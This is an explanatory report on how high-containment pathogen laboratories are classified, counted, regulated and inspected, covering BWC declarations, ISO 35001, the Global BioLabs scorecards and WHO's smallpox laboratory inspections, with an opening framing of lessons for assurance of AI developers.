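# High-containment laboratory safety: how states failed to reassure one another, and what AI assurance can learn

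## What high-containment laboratories are and who checks them

High-containment laboratories are buildings, or sealed suites within buildings, where people work with pathogens that can kill. Doctors and researchers need them to diagnose dangerous infections, to learn how viruses spread and to develop vaccines and drugs. If a technician catches a contagious virus at work and takes it home, it can spread to countries whose governments had no say in how the laboratory trained its staff or maintained its air filters, and usually no way of finding out. Many states license and inspect the laboratories on their own soil, but no state has a routine way to check how safely another state runs its laboratories. The companies that build the most capable AI models raise a similar problem, since an accident at one of them could also harm people abroad.

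Specialists distinguish biosafety, the practices and equipment that prevent accidental infection or release, from biosecurity, which aims to prevent theft, misuse and deliberate release. Most of what follows concerns biosafety.

### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Pathogens fall into four risk groups and laboratories into four biosafety levels, but a pathogen's risk group does not by itself determine the biosafety level needed to work with it.

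Risk groups classify pathogens by how ill they make people, how easily they spread, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definitions. Group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Group 3 agents can kill the person they infect but pose a low risk to the community, and treatment may exist. Group 4 agents endanger both the person and the community, and there is usually no treatment or vaccine.

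A biosafety level (BSL) is a set of precautions for a particular piece of work. The table is based on *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a comparison of national rules by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. A safety cabinet is a ventilated, partly enclosed workbench that draws air away from the worker's face.

| Level | Agents | Typical precautions |
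|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-known agents that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Lab coat, gloves and eye protection; work on an open bench |
| BSL-2 | Moderate-risk agents that may cause disease if someone inhales or swallows them or gets them on the skin | As above, plus a safety cabinet for anything that may splash or form an aerosol |
| BSL-3 | Agents that may travel through the air and cause potentially lethal disease | All work in a safety cabinet; sometimes respirators |
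| BSL-4 | Agents with a high risk of airborne spread and life-threatening disease, with no vaccine or treatment | Airtight rooms, filtered exhaust air, often full-body suits |

A pathogen's risk group does not by itself determine the biosafety level, because much of the danger depends on what people do with the pathogen. HIV is a Risk Group 3 virus, but hospitals routinely test blood for it at BSL-2; growing it in concentrated form calls for BSL-3. Garbuglia and colleagues stress that the level should come from a risk assessment of the specific procedure. This leaves room for judgement, and national authorities recommend different levels for the same high-risk pathogens.

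Some laboratories describe themselves as "BSL-3+", a level between BSL-3 and BSL-4 that means BSL-3 with extra precautions of their own choosing. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) lists 57 of them. They most often study highly pathogenic bird flu, and some have hosted experiments to make potential pandemic viruses more virulent or more transmissible. No international guidance sets out which precautions a BSL-3+ laboratory must take, and there is little or no research on whether the extra precautions make such work safe enough.

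### Inside a BSL-4 laboratory

A BSL-4 laboratory has nested barriers, the innermost of which separates the worker from the pathogen. In a "suit laboratory", people wear full-body suits with their own air supply at positive pressure, so that air blows out through a tear instead of leaking in. In a "cabinet laboratory", they reach through fixed gloves into a line of sealed cabinets. Of the 49 laboratories for which King's College London has this information, 41 use suits, seven use cabinets and one uses both.

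The room itself is the next layer of containment. Fans keep its air pressure lower than that outside, so air flows inward through any leak, and high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters remove microbes from the exhaust. BSL-3 laboratories have these features too, and people enter them through an airlock with two doors. A BSL-4 room is also airtight.

Anything that leaves a high-containment laboratory must be free of live pathogens. Staff in suits pass through a chemical shower, solid waste goes through an autoclave (a pressurised steam steriliser), and liquid waste must be treated with heat or chemicals before it reaches a sewer. Investigators linked a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease among British livestock to a damaged wastewater pipe at the high-containment site at Pirbright. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated in nature, but vaccine makers still used it.

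Containment depends on the staff. When SARS escaped from a BSL-3 laboratory in Singapore in 2003, investigators found that the virus had contaminated a sample of West Nile virus. According to Garbuglia and colleagues, they also found poorly trained staff, bad record-keeping, air-filter problems and faulty equipment, most of which building plans would not have shown.

BSL-4 laboratories are often small and in populated areas. Nearly half of those with a known floor area are smaller than 200 square metres, about the size of a singles tennis court. Roughly three-quarters are, or will be, within 2.5 miles of more than 50,000 people.

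### How many there are

There is no agreed register of high-containment laboratories, and the published counts differ by a factor of more than two.

The count with the clearest method comes from Global BioLabs, a mapping project at King's College London and George Mason University in Virginia. Its researchers started from earlier lists, searched institutional websites and the literature, wrote to the laboratories and asked outside experts to review the result. They found 59 BSL-4 laboratories in 23 countries in 2021 and 69 in 27 countries by early 2023. Both totals include laboratories that had not yet been built. Only 51 of the 69 were operating; three were under construction and 15 were planned. The Japan Times (2023) reported that there were 25 about a decade earlier.

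Garbuglia and colleagues also cite two other figures. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for public health, reported 43. A 2025 mapping study by Muluneh and colleagues counted 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries. It also counted 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States.

Global BioLabs and WHO disagree partly about which laboratories to include. Excluding those that are planned or under construction reduces the gap between their counts from 26 to eight. Similar exclusions explain most of an older discrepancy in US counts that Garbuglia and colleagues find worrying. In 2007 and 2008, two groups listed 11 and 12 BSL-4 laboratories in the United States, while GAO listed five. Without unfinished and unconfirmed laboratories, the two longer lists each fall to seven.

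Countries also define maximum containment differently, which complicates the count. Global BioLabs used the criteria in WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*. Its researchers told Popular Science, in *Regardless of COVID-19's origins, experts say it's time to tighten up biosecurity*, that they still hoped to add BSL-4 laboratories working only on animal pathogens. The 2023 data include seven laboratories that do only animal research, so some of the rise from 59 to 69 may reflect a wider search as well as new projects. None of these adjustments comes close to explaining the figure of 110, which is more than double the number of laboratories Global BioLabs found in operation.

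The uncertainty is much larger for BSL-3 laboratories. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found no comprehensive list, so for *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* they searched scientific papers for BSL-3 work. *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness* reports that this search found laboratories in 57 countries, whereas the study by Muluneh and colleagues found them in 149. A search of papers will miss a hospital laboratory that diagnoses tuberculosis and publishes nothing, so 57 is surely too low. Without a register, nobody can tell how accurate the higher number is. This is the most basic obstacle to any kind of assurance between states, because a government cannot judge the safety of a laboratory it does not know about.

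### How countries license and inspect their own

The United States has several oversight systems. The main biosafety handbook, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), defines the four levels but is only advice. NIH's rules on genetically modified material bind institutions that take NIH money for such research. The rules on "select agents" bind everyone, but cover only a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium.

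Anyone who wants to hold a listed agent must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run jointly. The FBI checks the records of each person who will have access. The laboratory must write safety, security and incident plans, train its staff every year, keep an inventory and report any theft, loss or release at once. Inspectors may visit without notice. If they find serious faults, the program can agree on a corrective plan with the laboratory, suspend or revoke its registration, or refer it to investigators who may seek fines.

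At the end of 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program oversaw 230 organisations and 8,902 people with approved access. That year it carried out 196 inspections, referred one organisation for investigation and passed 14 matters to the FBI. It did not suspend or revoke any registrations. In 2025 it issued 164 final inspection reports, after an average of 19 business days.

In its *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, NIH proposed to replace its rules on genetically modified material with a policy on all biohazards, including unmodified pathogens. The new policy would cover all such research at any institution that receives NIH funding, whoever pays for the project. NIH also asked whether risk groups are still a useful starting point, especially for agents that researchers have modified. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes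 a final version. A private laboratory with no NIH money and no select agents would still fall outside both the NIH policy and the select agent rules. NIH asked only how to encourage such laboratories to comply voluntarily.

The United Kingdom's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, inspects laboratories that handle the most dangerous human pathogens and licenses work with specified animal pathogens. The virologist Wendy Barclay, in *Establishing a blueprint for safe biosecurity research*, calls the British approach to risky virus research "cautious yet open" and suggests it as a model for other countries. China's State Council issued regulations in 2004 that set criteria for supervision, procedures for handling pathogens and legal liability for breaches. These regulations require BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories to have national accreditation.

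In a two-year study comparing these systems, GAO reduced the American handbook to ten components, such as risk assessment, training and inventory management, and looked for matching language in the public documents of ten members of the G20 group of large economies. China's documents matched all ten components at least in part, and seven of them fully. Britain's matched eight, with nothing comparable on biosecurity programmes or inventories. Japan's matched none, because the documents GAO found cover narrower classes of agents.

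GAO compared countries' documents. It did not examine whether any country enforces its rules, and it notes that a laboratory may do better or worse than its government's documents. The comparison therefore does not show that Chinese laboratories are safer than British ones or that Japanese ones are the least safe, and GAO does not claim that it does. Two of the Chinese documents it used were also out of date. Chinese officials confirmed the list in March 2025 but mentioned late in the project that these two had already been revised, which left GAO no time to use the new versions.

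### Accidents, and who reports them

Accident records should be better evidence of practice than rules are. The broadest recent survey, which Garbuglia and colleagues summarise, found 309 incidents worldwide between 2000 and 2021, involving 51 pathogens. Eight incidents were fatal. The survey covered both infections of laboratory staff and escapes of pathogens from the laboratory, and it attributed 69.3% of incidents to procedural errors by personnel. If that share is roughly right, training and supervision matter at least as much as physical containment, and they are harder to judge from abroad.

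But the survey could only include reported accidents, and many countries neither require reporting nor penalize failure to report. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, reviewed earlier catalogues of accidents and found none complete, partly because the underlying case studies rely on self-reporting. Underreporting may distort the recorded causes as well as the total, because people notice a needle-stick but may miss a slow leak through a worn seal.

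Canadian data give some idea of how many accidents go unreported elsewhere, because Canadian law obliges laboratories to report them. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, counted 928 reported events from 2016 to 2022, including 361 confirmed exposures. Most exposures do not make anyone ill. El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022), in *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, describe just nine exposure incidents that led to infection. That is 1.5 a year, about a tenth of the roughly 14 a year that the worldwide survey found. Canada has around half a percent of the world's people, and even allowing for its many laboratories, it seems unlikely to have a tenth of the world's laboratory accidents. More probably, most accidents elsewhere are never published in a journal.

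A country that counts laboratory releases honestly can look worse than one that doesn't count them at all. In 2023 the US Federal Select Agent Program received 215 reports of releases, a category that includes any exposure of a worker. One worker fell ill, and nobody passed an infection on. A foreign reader couldn't tell from the number of reports alone whether the laboratories were careless or the reporting system was working.

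Other governments also learn about a laboratory's habits from accidents too large to miss, but only after the harm is done. In 2019, a leak in the Chinese city of Lanzhou spread *Brucella* bacteria through the air to laboratory staff and people living nearby. Garbuglia and colleagues associate the leak with expired disinfectant. By the end of November 2020, the city's health commission had reported 10,528 cases.

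### Competence assurance

A worried government still lacks competence assurance, meaning evidence that lets it judge whether operators in another country can work safely. Evidence of peaceful intentions doesn't provide this, because even a laboratory with no interest in weapons can have a cracked drain.

Competence assurance requires five things. The first is a standard that states the requirements the laboratory must meet. The second is evidence, such as maintenance records, test results, incident reports and observations of how people work at the bench. The third is an assessor with enough expertise to understand that evidence and enough independence from the operator for others to believe the verdict. The fourth is access for the assessor to the site, the records and the staff. The fifth is a consequence for a bad finding, such as a repair order, a lost licence or a partner's withdrawal.

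The select agent program has all five parts inside the United States. GAO's comparison of foreign rules had a standard, capable assessors and many documents, but no access to any laboratory and no way to attach consequences to its findings. Between states, the parts exist only separately. Voluntary standards such as ISO 35001 set out how to manage biological risk. WHO publishes guidance on laboratory safety but inspects only the two laboratories that hold smallpox virus. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, has no inspection system and deals far more with what states intend to do with pathogens than with how carefully they handle them.

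## Voluntary standards and yearly declarations

International standards for high-containment laboratories exist, but they are voluntary. A government that worries about a laboratory abroad has no inspectors to send, so it has to rely on documents, such as a certificate or the yearly reports that members of the BWC exchange about their BSL-4 laboratories.

### WHO's Laboratory Biosafety Manual

The first edition of the manual, in 1983, gave detailed requirements for BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. The fourth edition, in 2020, moved away from fixed levels. According to Garbuglia and colleagues, a laboratory now chooses its precautions based on the hazard, the procedure and local conditions, rather than on the containment level alone.

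A fixed level for each virus would ignore how much the danger depends on the procedure, but the change to risk assessment makes it harder for outsiders to compare laboratories. A visitor can easily check a laboratory against a manual's list of BSL-3 features. If the manual instead tells the laboratory to assess its own risks, the visitor has to judge whether the assessment was sound, which takes expert knowledge, details of the experiments and a copy of the assessment. The manual is only guidance, so no laboratory has to show its assessment to a foreign government.

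National rules differ on the containment level for diagnostic work on Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus, a Risk Group 4 pathogen. Garbuglia and colleagues report that six European countries, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, recommend BSL-4. The United States, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Slovenia and Georgia allow the work at BSL-3, while Bulgaria, Turkey and Serbia recommend BSL-2. Some of this variation may be sensible, because staff can kill the virus in a sample before most tests and then work safely at a lower level. An outsider who knows only the level can't tell whether a Bulgarian laboratory is taking a bigger risk than a French one or using a safer procedure.

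### What ISO 35001 requires

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 35001, the first international standard specifically for managing biological risk in laboratories, in 2019. Auditors can certify a laboratory against it. It is a management-system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality control, so it requires an organisation to have a procedure for finding its own risks, controlling them, checking that the controls work and improving those controls. It does not specify how thick a wall should be or how many filters a room needs. The following account of its clauses comes from Garbuglia and colleagues.

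Clause 6 covers planning, including the risk assessment. The laboratory identifies every biological hazard or threat that could lead to an incident, works out how each could cause harm, and scores it. It must also check that its precautions worked, for example by confirming that an incident has not recurred since the repair.

The laboratory must also keep a register of all incidents, whether a person or equipment was at fault. The register is internal, though it would probably be the laboratory's most useful document for a foreign government, since it would show how often things go wrong and whether staff report them.

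Clause 7 covers resources, documents and training, which has to be continuous. Staff must hear about changes in procedure and about recent incidents.

Clause 8 covers daily operations, including change control. Before a laboratory starts work on a new pathogen, it must review all its procedures and safety measures, tell all staff about the pathogen and retrain them where necessary. Without this rule, a laboratory could keep relying on an assessment it wrote for a different virus. The clause also requires scheduled maintenance, such as replacing HEPA filters, and supervision of the outside firms that service autoclaves or take away waste.

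Clauses 9 and 10 cover monitoring, audit and correction. The laboratory should watch for weak signals, such as a recurring minor fault, because these may precede a serious failure. When something goes wrong, it must find the cause quickly and set deadlines for fixing it.

These requirements are sensible. They cover the kinds of failure that led to the Singapore SARS escape. Since procedural errors seem to cause most reported incidents, a standard for management could prevent more accidents than a standard for buildings.

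### Why a certificate does not show that a laboratory is contained

An ISO 35001 auditor checks a laboratory's management system. The auditor can confirm that the laboratory has a schedule for replacing its air filters and that its records match the schedule, but someone has to take engineering measurements to find out whether air leaks around the filters.

Specialists also use the word "certification" for that measurement. In a BSL-3 laboratory, engineers or inspectors check airflow, pressure differences, filters, safety cabinets and alarms. In a BSL-4 laboratory, they may also check that the room is airtight and that containment holds when the ventilation fails. Each country decides who does these checks and which requirements apply, and Garbuglia and colleagues find no internationally harmonised scheme.

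A laboratory could pass either check and fail the other. For example, it may have excellent paperwork but a cracked drain missing from the maintenance list, or perfect filters but staff who don't know the emergency procedure. Garbuglia and colleagues conclude that no existing certification system has the authority to verify the structure of a laboratory building or to assess in detail what people do inside it. They are one of several groups that have proposed an international body to do both.

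There are no agreed criteria for constructing high-containment laboratories. As far as Garbuglia and colleagues know, only one BSL-4 laboratory, at the Wuhan Institute of Virology (WIV) in China, has explicitly declared that its building can withstand a magnitude 7 earthquake. Others may be just as strong, but a foreign government would have to ask to find out.

Two laboratories can hold valid ISO 35001 certificates and still take different precautions, because the standard requires each organisation to comply with local biosafety rules, which differ. One certified laboratory could test for Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever at BSL-2 and another at BSL-4.

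There may be no certificates for a foreign government to look at. *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot*, a June 2025 commentary from RAND, an American research institute, reports that none of the BSL-4 laboratories documented by Global BioLabs had "signed" ISO 35001. Laboratories don't sign ISO standards. They can follow one without a certificate or pay an auditor to certify them, and the commentary does not explain which it means or how anyone checked. A few laboratories may have adopted the standard since then, but in September 2026 Garbuglia and colleagues still described its use as limited. In some European countries no accredited body can carry out the audit, and national authorities generally don't require a certificate before they license a laboratory, so a laboratory has little to gain from paying for one.

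### What the global health agreements cover

WHO also runs Joint External Evaluations, in which a country volunteers to have outside experts assess its preparedness for health emergencies. These evaluations come closer than any other procedure in this section to a visit by an independent assessor. They cover biosafety, but the experts assess the country's system as a whole. Another government may learn whether the country has biosafety rules and training programmes, but not whether staff at a particular laboratory follow them. RAND proposes a similar voluntary assessment of laboratories every two years, which would be unnecessary if the existing evaluations already covered them.

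The International Health Regulations, unlike the evaluations, are binding. They require governments to notify WHO of outbreaks that could spread internationally, including those caused by laboratory accidents, but most accidents infect nobody or only the worker involved. The amendments WHO's members adopted in 2024 added no general duty to report laboratory accidents, and RAND was still calling for one a year later.

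In May 2025 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. RAND counts only two references in it to "laboratory biological risk management", but this is a crude test, since one firm obligation could matter more than 20 mentions. RAND's more serious complaint is that states have no international duty to report on their BSL-4 laboratories and that no international body has a mandate to collect such reports. This is slightly overstated, because BWC members have agreed to exchange information about these laboratories, and a small United Nations office collects it.

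### What states declare under the Biological Weapons Convention

In 1986 the members of the BWC agreed to exchange information every year. These exchanges, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), were meant to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about whether a country was making weapons. Members expanded the reporting forms in 1991, made minor changes in 2011, and have not changed them since.

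The table lists what a state fills in about its laboratories on the *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures*, which the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes.

| Form | Information about laboratories |
|---|---|
| A, part 1(i) | For each site with a BSL-4 laboratory: name, operator, address, funding, the number and size of its BSL-4 units, and a general description of the work, including types of microbe |
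| A, part 1(ii) | Only if the state declares no BSL-4 laboratory: the highest level in use, by answering yes or no for BSL-3 and, if applicable, BSL-2 |
| A, part 2 | Aims and funding of any biodefence programme and, for each main site, staff numbers, publications and floor area at BSL-2, BSL-3 and BSL-4 |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease, with the suspected source, the number of cases and the measures taken |
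| E | Yes or no: whether the state has laws, regulations or other measures on biosafety and biosecurity, and whether they have changed in the past year |

The other three forms concern publication policy, vaccine factories, and past biological programmes, including weapons programmes. UNODA's *How to submit*, the instructions on the official website, still listed the same six forms in June 2026.

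A foreign government can learn from Form A that a BSL-4 laboratory exists, who funds it and roughly what it studies. This is useful because published counts of these laboratories differ widely. But none of the forms has a space for accidents, inspection results, staff training or the condition of the air filters. A country that enforces a thorough biosafety law gives the same "yes" on Form E as one that doesn't enforce its law, although other members may ask to see the law's text.

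Form B comes closest to accident reporting. Members agreed that reporting an unusual outbreak is particularly important if it occurs near a laboratory declared on Form A. Governments should send a first report promptly, and members encourage them to invite foreign experts to help. But members also recorded that no universal standard defines what counts as unusual, so each government decides for itself. A government may therefore never report the case of a technician who catches a dangerous virus and recovers in isolation.

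### The missing BSL-3 laboratories

Form A leaves out most high-containment laboratories. A country without a BSL-4 laboratory only has to answer "yes" or "no" on whether it has BSL-3 laboratories. It may add how many there are, where they are and what they work on, but it does not have to. This is less than King's College London suggests when it summarises the form as requiring information about BSL-3 laboratories from these countries.

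Once a country builds its first BSL-4 laboratory, it starts describing that laboratory in some detail but no longer has to say whether it has any BSL-3 laboratories. The United States, which has nearly half of the world's known BSL-3 laboratories, does not have to declare them on this part of the form.

The one exception is for BSL-3 laboratories that are part of a main site in a national biodefence programme, whose floor area the government gives in part 2. This makes sense in a weapons treaty, because it is more natural to suspect a military laboratory than a university hospital, but it makes less sense for biosafety. If a BSL-3 laboratory like the one in Singapore had no role in biodefence, other governments would learn at most that its country had some BSL-3 laboratories.

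About 97% of high-containment laboratories are BSL-3, if the 2025 count by Muluneh and colleagues is roughly right. King's College London notes that states have no duty to declare "BSL-3+" laboratories either.

### Who files, and who reads the filings

An official called the national contact point usually prepares the report. The official has to gather information from ministries and laboratories, and in many countries has no legal power to demand it. The report covers activities in the previous calendar year and is due by 15 April. A state with no changes to report can tick a box marked "nothing new to declare" and give the year of its last full answer.

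The report goes to the BWC's Implementation Support Unit, a four-person office in Geneva, which posts it on a website. The state decides whether the public can read it or only other members.

More states now file yearly declarations. Between 78 and 92 did so each year from 2017 to 2021. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), one of the analyst Richard Guthrie's reports on BWC meetings, gives 106 for 2023 and a record 113 for 2024. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) gives 108 for 2025, as of 12 September. The treaty had 189 members by then, so more than two-fifths had not yet filed that year.

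The unit's chief, Daniel Feakes, gave members more detail in August 2025, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). The number of members that had never filed a declaration had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35, but only 63, a third of the membership, had filed in each of the past six years. Feakes credited much of the growth in filing to training funded by voluntary donations and warned that it could reverse if the donations stopped.

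The share of reports made public has not grown. It was 35 to 40% from 2017 to 2021 and 35% in August 2025. Countries with BSL-4 laboratories, whose reports matter most here, are no more likely to publish theirs. King's College London counted 27 countries that had or planned such laboratories in early 2023. Nine of them published their reports, 16 filed restricted ones and two did not file. Foreign governments can still read a restricted report, but local scientists and journalists, who might notice that a laboratory was missing from the report, cannot.

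Nobody verifies the reports. The unit collects and distributes them, but it has no mandate from members to check them and no inspectors to send. Negotiations on a protocol that would have added inspections to the treaty collapsed in 2001. Feakes reminded members that the reports were not designed to assess compliance. Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 experts for *BWC confidence-building measures* and found doubts about whether the reports were complete and accurate.

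Many governments do not read other countries' yearly declarations. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit asked national contact points whether they did. Of the roughly 60 who answered, 29% said never, 30% hardly ever, 34% sometimes and 7% regularly. The poll was small and informal, and an intelligence agency might read declarations that the contact point ignores. But officials who travel to Geneva for a workshop on the treaty are probably more interested than most. A government that expects few readers has little reason to answer carefully.

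Even so, the exercise has some value. Guthrie points out that filling in the forms makes a government check whether it knows about all the relevant work on its territory, and gets ministries talking that otherwise would not. He also sees a trade-off in any reform, because shorter forms would bring in more reports with less information in each, while longer ones might discourage countries from reporting.

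Members have discussed reform since 2023 in a working group that decides by consensus. Iran told the August 2025 meeting that the group did not need to create a new procedure for updating the forms. Switzerland wanted the unit to summarise what the reports contain as well as count them. Russia has made the most specific proposals for new questions. It wants states to declare animal vaccine factories and military biological work that they carry out in other countries. Neither change would add ordinary BSL-3 laboratories to Form A.

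The working group was still negotiating updates in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Its last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. The treaty's yearly general meeting has helped little. In 2025 it opened and closed on the same day after Russia raised procedural objections, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

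### The Global BioLabs scorecards

Because official channels provided so little information, Global BioLabs tried to grade countries from the outside. Its scorecards, published by King's College London in 2023, cover the 27 countries that had or planned a BSL-4 laboratory.

The researchers chose 41 measures, mostly by comparing six existing frameworks, including ISO 35001 and the Joint External Evaluations. Eighteen measures, worth 20 points, concern biosafety, and another 18, worth 18 points, concern biosecurity. The last five, worth ten points, concern oversight of dual-use research, meaning peaceful research whose results someone could misuse. On most measures, a country gets one point for having a relevant national rule. Only binding rules that the public can read count, so a country gets no credit for guidelines.

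Canada scored highest, with 46 points out of 48, followed by the United States with 42 and Australia and the United Kingdom with 40 each. China scored 33. The lowest scorers were Côte d'Ivoire with five, Gabon with four and Saudi Arabia with three. Many countries lost points on oversight of dual-use research. France, for example, scored 19 out of 20 for biosafety and full marks for biosecurity, but only one out of ten for dual-use research.

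On biosafety alone, 21 of the 27 countries scored high. Australia and Canada got full marks, Japan and the United States scored 19, and China and the United Kingdom scored 18. A foreign government could use these scores to find countries with obvious gaps in their laws. India scored 5, although it had two BSL-4 laboratories and had announced plans for four more.

But the scores depend heavily on which documents the researchers count. Japan scored a nearly perfect 19, yet it matched nothing in GAO's comparison of national rules. Both exercises may have followed their own methods correctly, but a government that read only one would badly misjudge how far the experts agree about Japan.

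The one-point scale also does not show how much a rule covers. The United States lost only one biosafety point, for having no single national body in charge. It got the full point for national biosafety legislation, although a private laboratory can fall outside both the select agent rules and NIH's requirements.

Like GAO's comparison, the scorecards grade laws, not practice. King's College London warns that the scores do not measure how rigorously a country implements its rules or how well its laboratories comply.

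To get a little closer to practice, the researchers also ranked the 27 countries on governance and stability, using indexes from organisations such as the World Bank and Transparency International. Countries that ranked higher tended to have better scorecards, with a correlation of 0.61. That is a fairly strong relationship, but it is between general measures of government and laws on paper, neither of which involved visiting a laboratory. The rankings are more useful for seeing where new laboratories will be. Countries in the lower half for governance had 12 of the 51 BSL-4 laboratories in operation and 10 of the 18 planned or under construction. King's College London points out that these countries still have time to strengthen their laws before the new laboratories open.

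## The smallpox laboratories that WHO inspects

Only two laboratories may hold variola, the virus that causes smallpox. One belongs to the CDC in Atlanta and the other to VECTOR, a Russian state research centre in Koltsovo, Siberia. WHO inspects these high-containment laboratories about every two years and publishes its findings.

### How two laboratories came to hold the virus

In 1975, near the end of the campaign to eradicate smallpox, 75 laboratories had stocks of the virus. *Post-Eradication Operations*, a chapter of WHO's official history of the campaign, describes how that number fell. WHO staff began trying to reduce it in 1976. Two years later smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, which gave other laboratories a strong reason to give up stocks they weren't using. By December 1979 only seven still had any. An expert commission recommended that at most four laboratories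 keep the virus, and that those laboratories report on their safety measures every year and accept WHO inspections.

South Africa was one of the last countries to give up its stock of smallpox virus. Its government was politically isolated, and its health authorities feared that without it they would struggle to diagnose a suspected case. The virologist Keith Dumbell gave them cloned fragments of the virus's DNA, which were useful for diagnosis but could not replicate. South Africa destroyed its virus in December 1983, with Dumbell as a witness.

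That left the CDC and an institute in Moscow, which sent its stock to VECTOR in 1994. WHO teams had been visiting laboratories with smallpox virus since 1978, and in 1983 they approved both remaining laboratories after renovations.

The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, has agreed several times that the two laboratories' virus stocks should be destroyed, but it keeps postponing the date. In 2011 the United States and Russia backed a five-year postponement. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Can Keep Smallpox* (2011), Iran led the opposition and the Assembly settled on three years. In 2024 the Assembly agreed that the laboratories could keep the virus for research. The next review is due by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

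The inspections are part of this bargain. In 2007 the Assembly told WHO to inspect both sites every two years and to publish the reports without sensitive details. Before the 2024 decision, members of WHO's Executive Board asked WHO to keep the inspections regular, according to *Smallpox eradication*, a commentary by the People's Health Movement, which wants the stocks destroyed. The United States and Russia want the other members to keep agreeing to postpone the stocks' destruction, so both have a reason to let inspectors in.

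WHO also controls what the two laboratories do with the virus. An advisory committee reviews each project, and nobody may work with live virus without WHO's permission. Under the rules in WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), nobody may genetically engineer the virus or try to make it from DNA, and no other laboratory may hold more than 20% of its genome. The committee receives detailed accounts of the work. For 2021, the CDC reported using live virus 28 times, 25 of them to develop antibody treatments.

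### One inspection, step by step

The fullest public account of an inspection, WHO (2018), covers the one at the CDC in May 2017. A team of international experts met for a day to go over the protocol and then spent five days on site. They came during the yearly maintenance shutdown, after staff had decontaminated the laboratory, so they could enter areas that are hard to reach when people are handling live virus.

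Two people from VECTOR observed the CDC inspection. They had to leave while the inspectors conferred and while the CDC received the results, but otherwise they could see that the Americans were getting the same treatment as the Russians. For the 2019 round, WHO also assigned the same team to both sites.

The inspectors took their agenda from the 16 headings of CWA 15793, a European document on managing biological risk and a forerunner of ISO 35001. The headings include risk assessment, training, protective equipment, decontamination and security. The inspectors did not assess whether the CDC conformed to the document. Their conclusion that the CDC met "international levels of biosafety and biosecurity" was an expert judgement, not the result of a test with a fixed pass mark.

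The WHO inspectors had much better evidence than other governments get from the yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention. They spent a full day inspecting the laboratory, its mechanical systems, the virus store, and the isolation hospital for exposed staff. Two of them entered the store. They read training records, committee minutes, decontamination data, and all the incident and near-miss reports since the previous visit.

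But the laboratory was shut, so the inspectors saw nobody at work. An earlier team had suggested that the CDC partly remedy this by recording its staff's work for inspectors to check later. In 2017 the inspectors chose security-camera footage of staff moving material out of the laboratory and found that it matched the written procedure. This is a useful check, though staff know where the cameras are, and one video is little evidence of how they work in an ordinary week.

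The inspectors rated each problem on a scale agreed with both laboratories. Priority 1 means that an improvement is advisable, Priority 2 that the laboratory must fix the problem in good time, and Priority 3 that it must act immediately. The inspectors also reviewed 13 findings from earlier visits, closing nine, partly closing one and leaving three open. The table gives some examples.

| Problem | Result in 2017 |
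|---|---|
| Air-hose couplings on the protective suits repeatedly trapped workers' gloves | Closed; the CDC was fitting a new design |
| Incident investigations did not always look for root causes | Closed; a new form requires it |
| Trainers did not consistently sign training records | Still open, Priority 2 |
| Regular maintenance left out some back-up filters | Still open, Priority 2 |
| The CDC needed to review its evidence that decontamination works on smallpox virus, which is hardier than Ebola virus | New, Priority 2 |
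| The isolation hospital needed clearer separation of clean and dirty areas | New, Priority 1 |

None of the problems was Priority 3. WHO did publish some awkward details, including that the inspectors asked for but never received a document on fumigating the isolation hospital's rooms.

WHO gave the CDC 30 days from receiving the report to propose a plan for fixing the remaining problems, and stated that responsibility for safety remained with the CDC. WHO cannot fine the CDC or withdraw a licence. If a problem persists, the next inspection team can give it a higher priority, and the Assembly can take notice. The consequence for a bad finding is the weakest of the five parts of competence assurance here.

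The inspections may also have made other laboratories safer. The 2017 team noted that the CDC had copied improvements from its smallpox laboratory to its other BSL-4 and BSL-3 suites.

### What is known about VECTOR

WHO publishes reports on VECTOR too. UN News' *Safety procedures at Russian smallpox lab satisfy UN health agency* reports that an early team concluded work with smallpox virus there was safe if staff strictly followed the existing protocols. After the 2016 visit, inspectors found that VECTOR met biosafety and biosecurity standards but "requested further work on some issues" (The Moscow Times, 2019).

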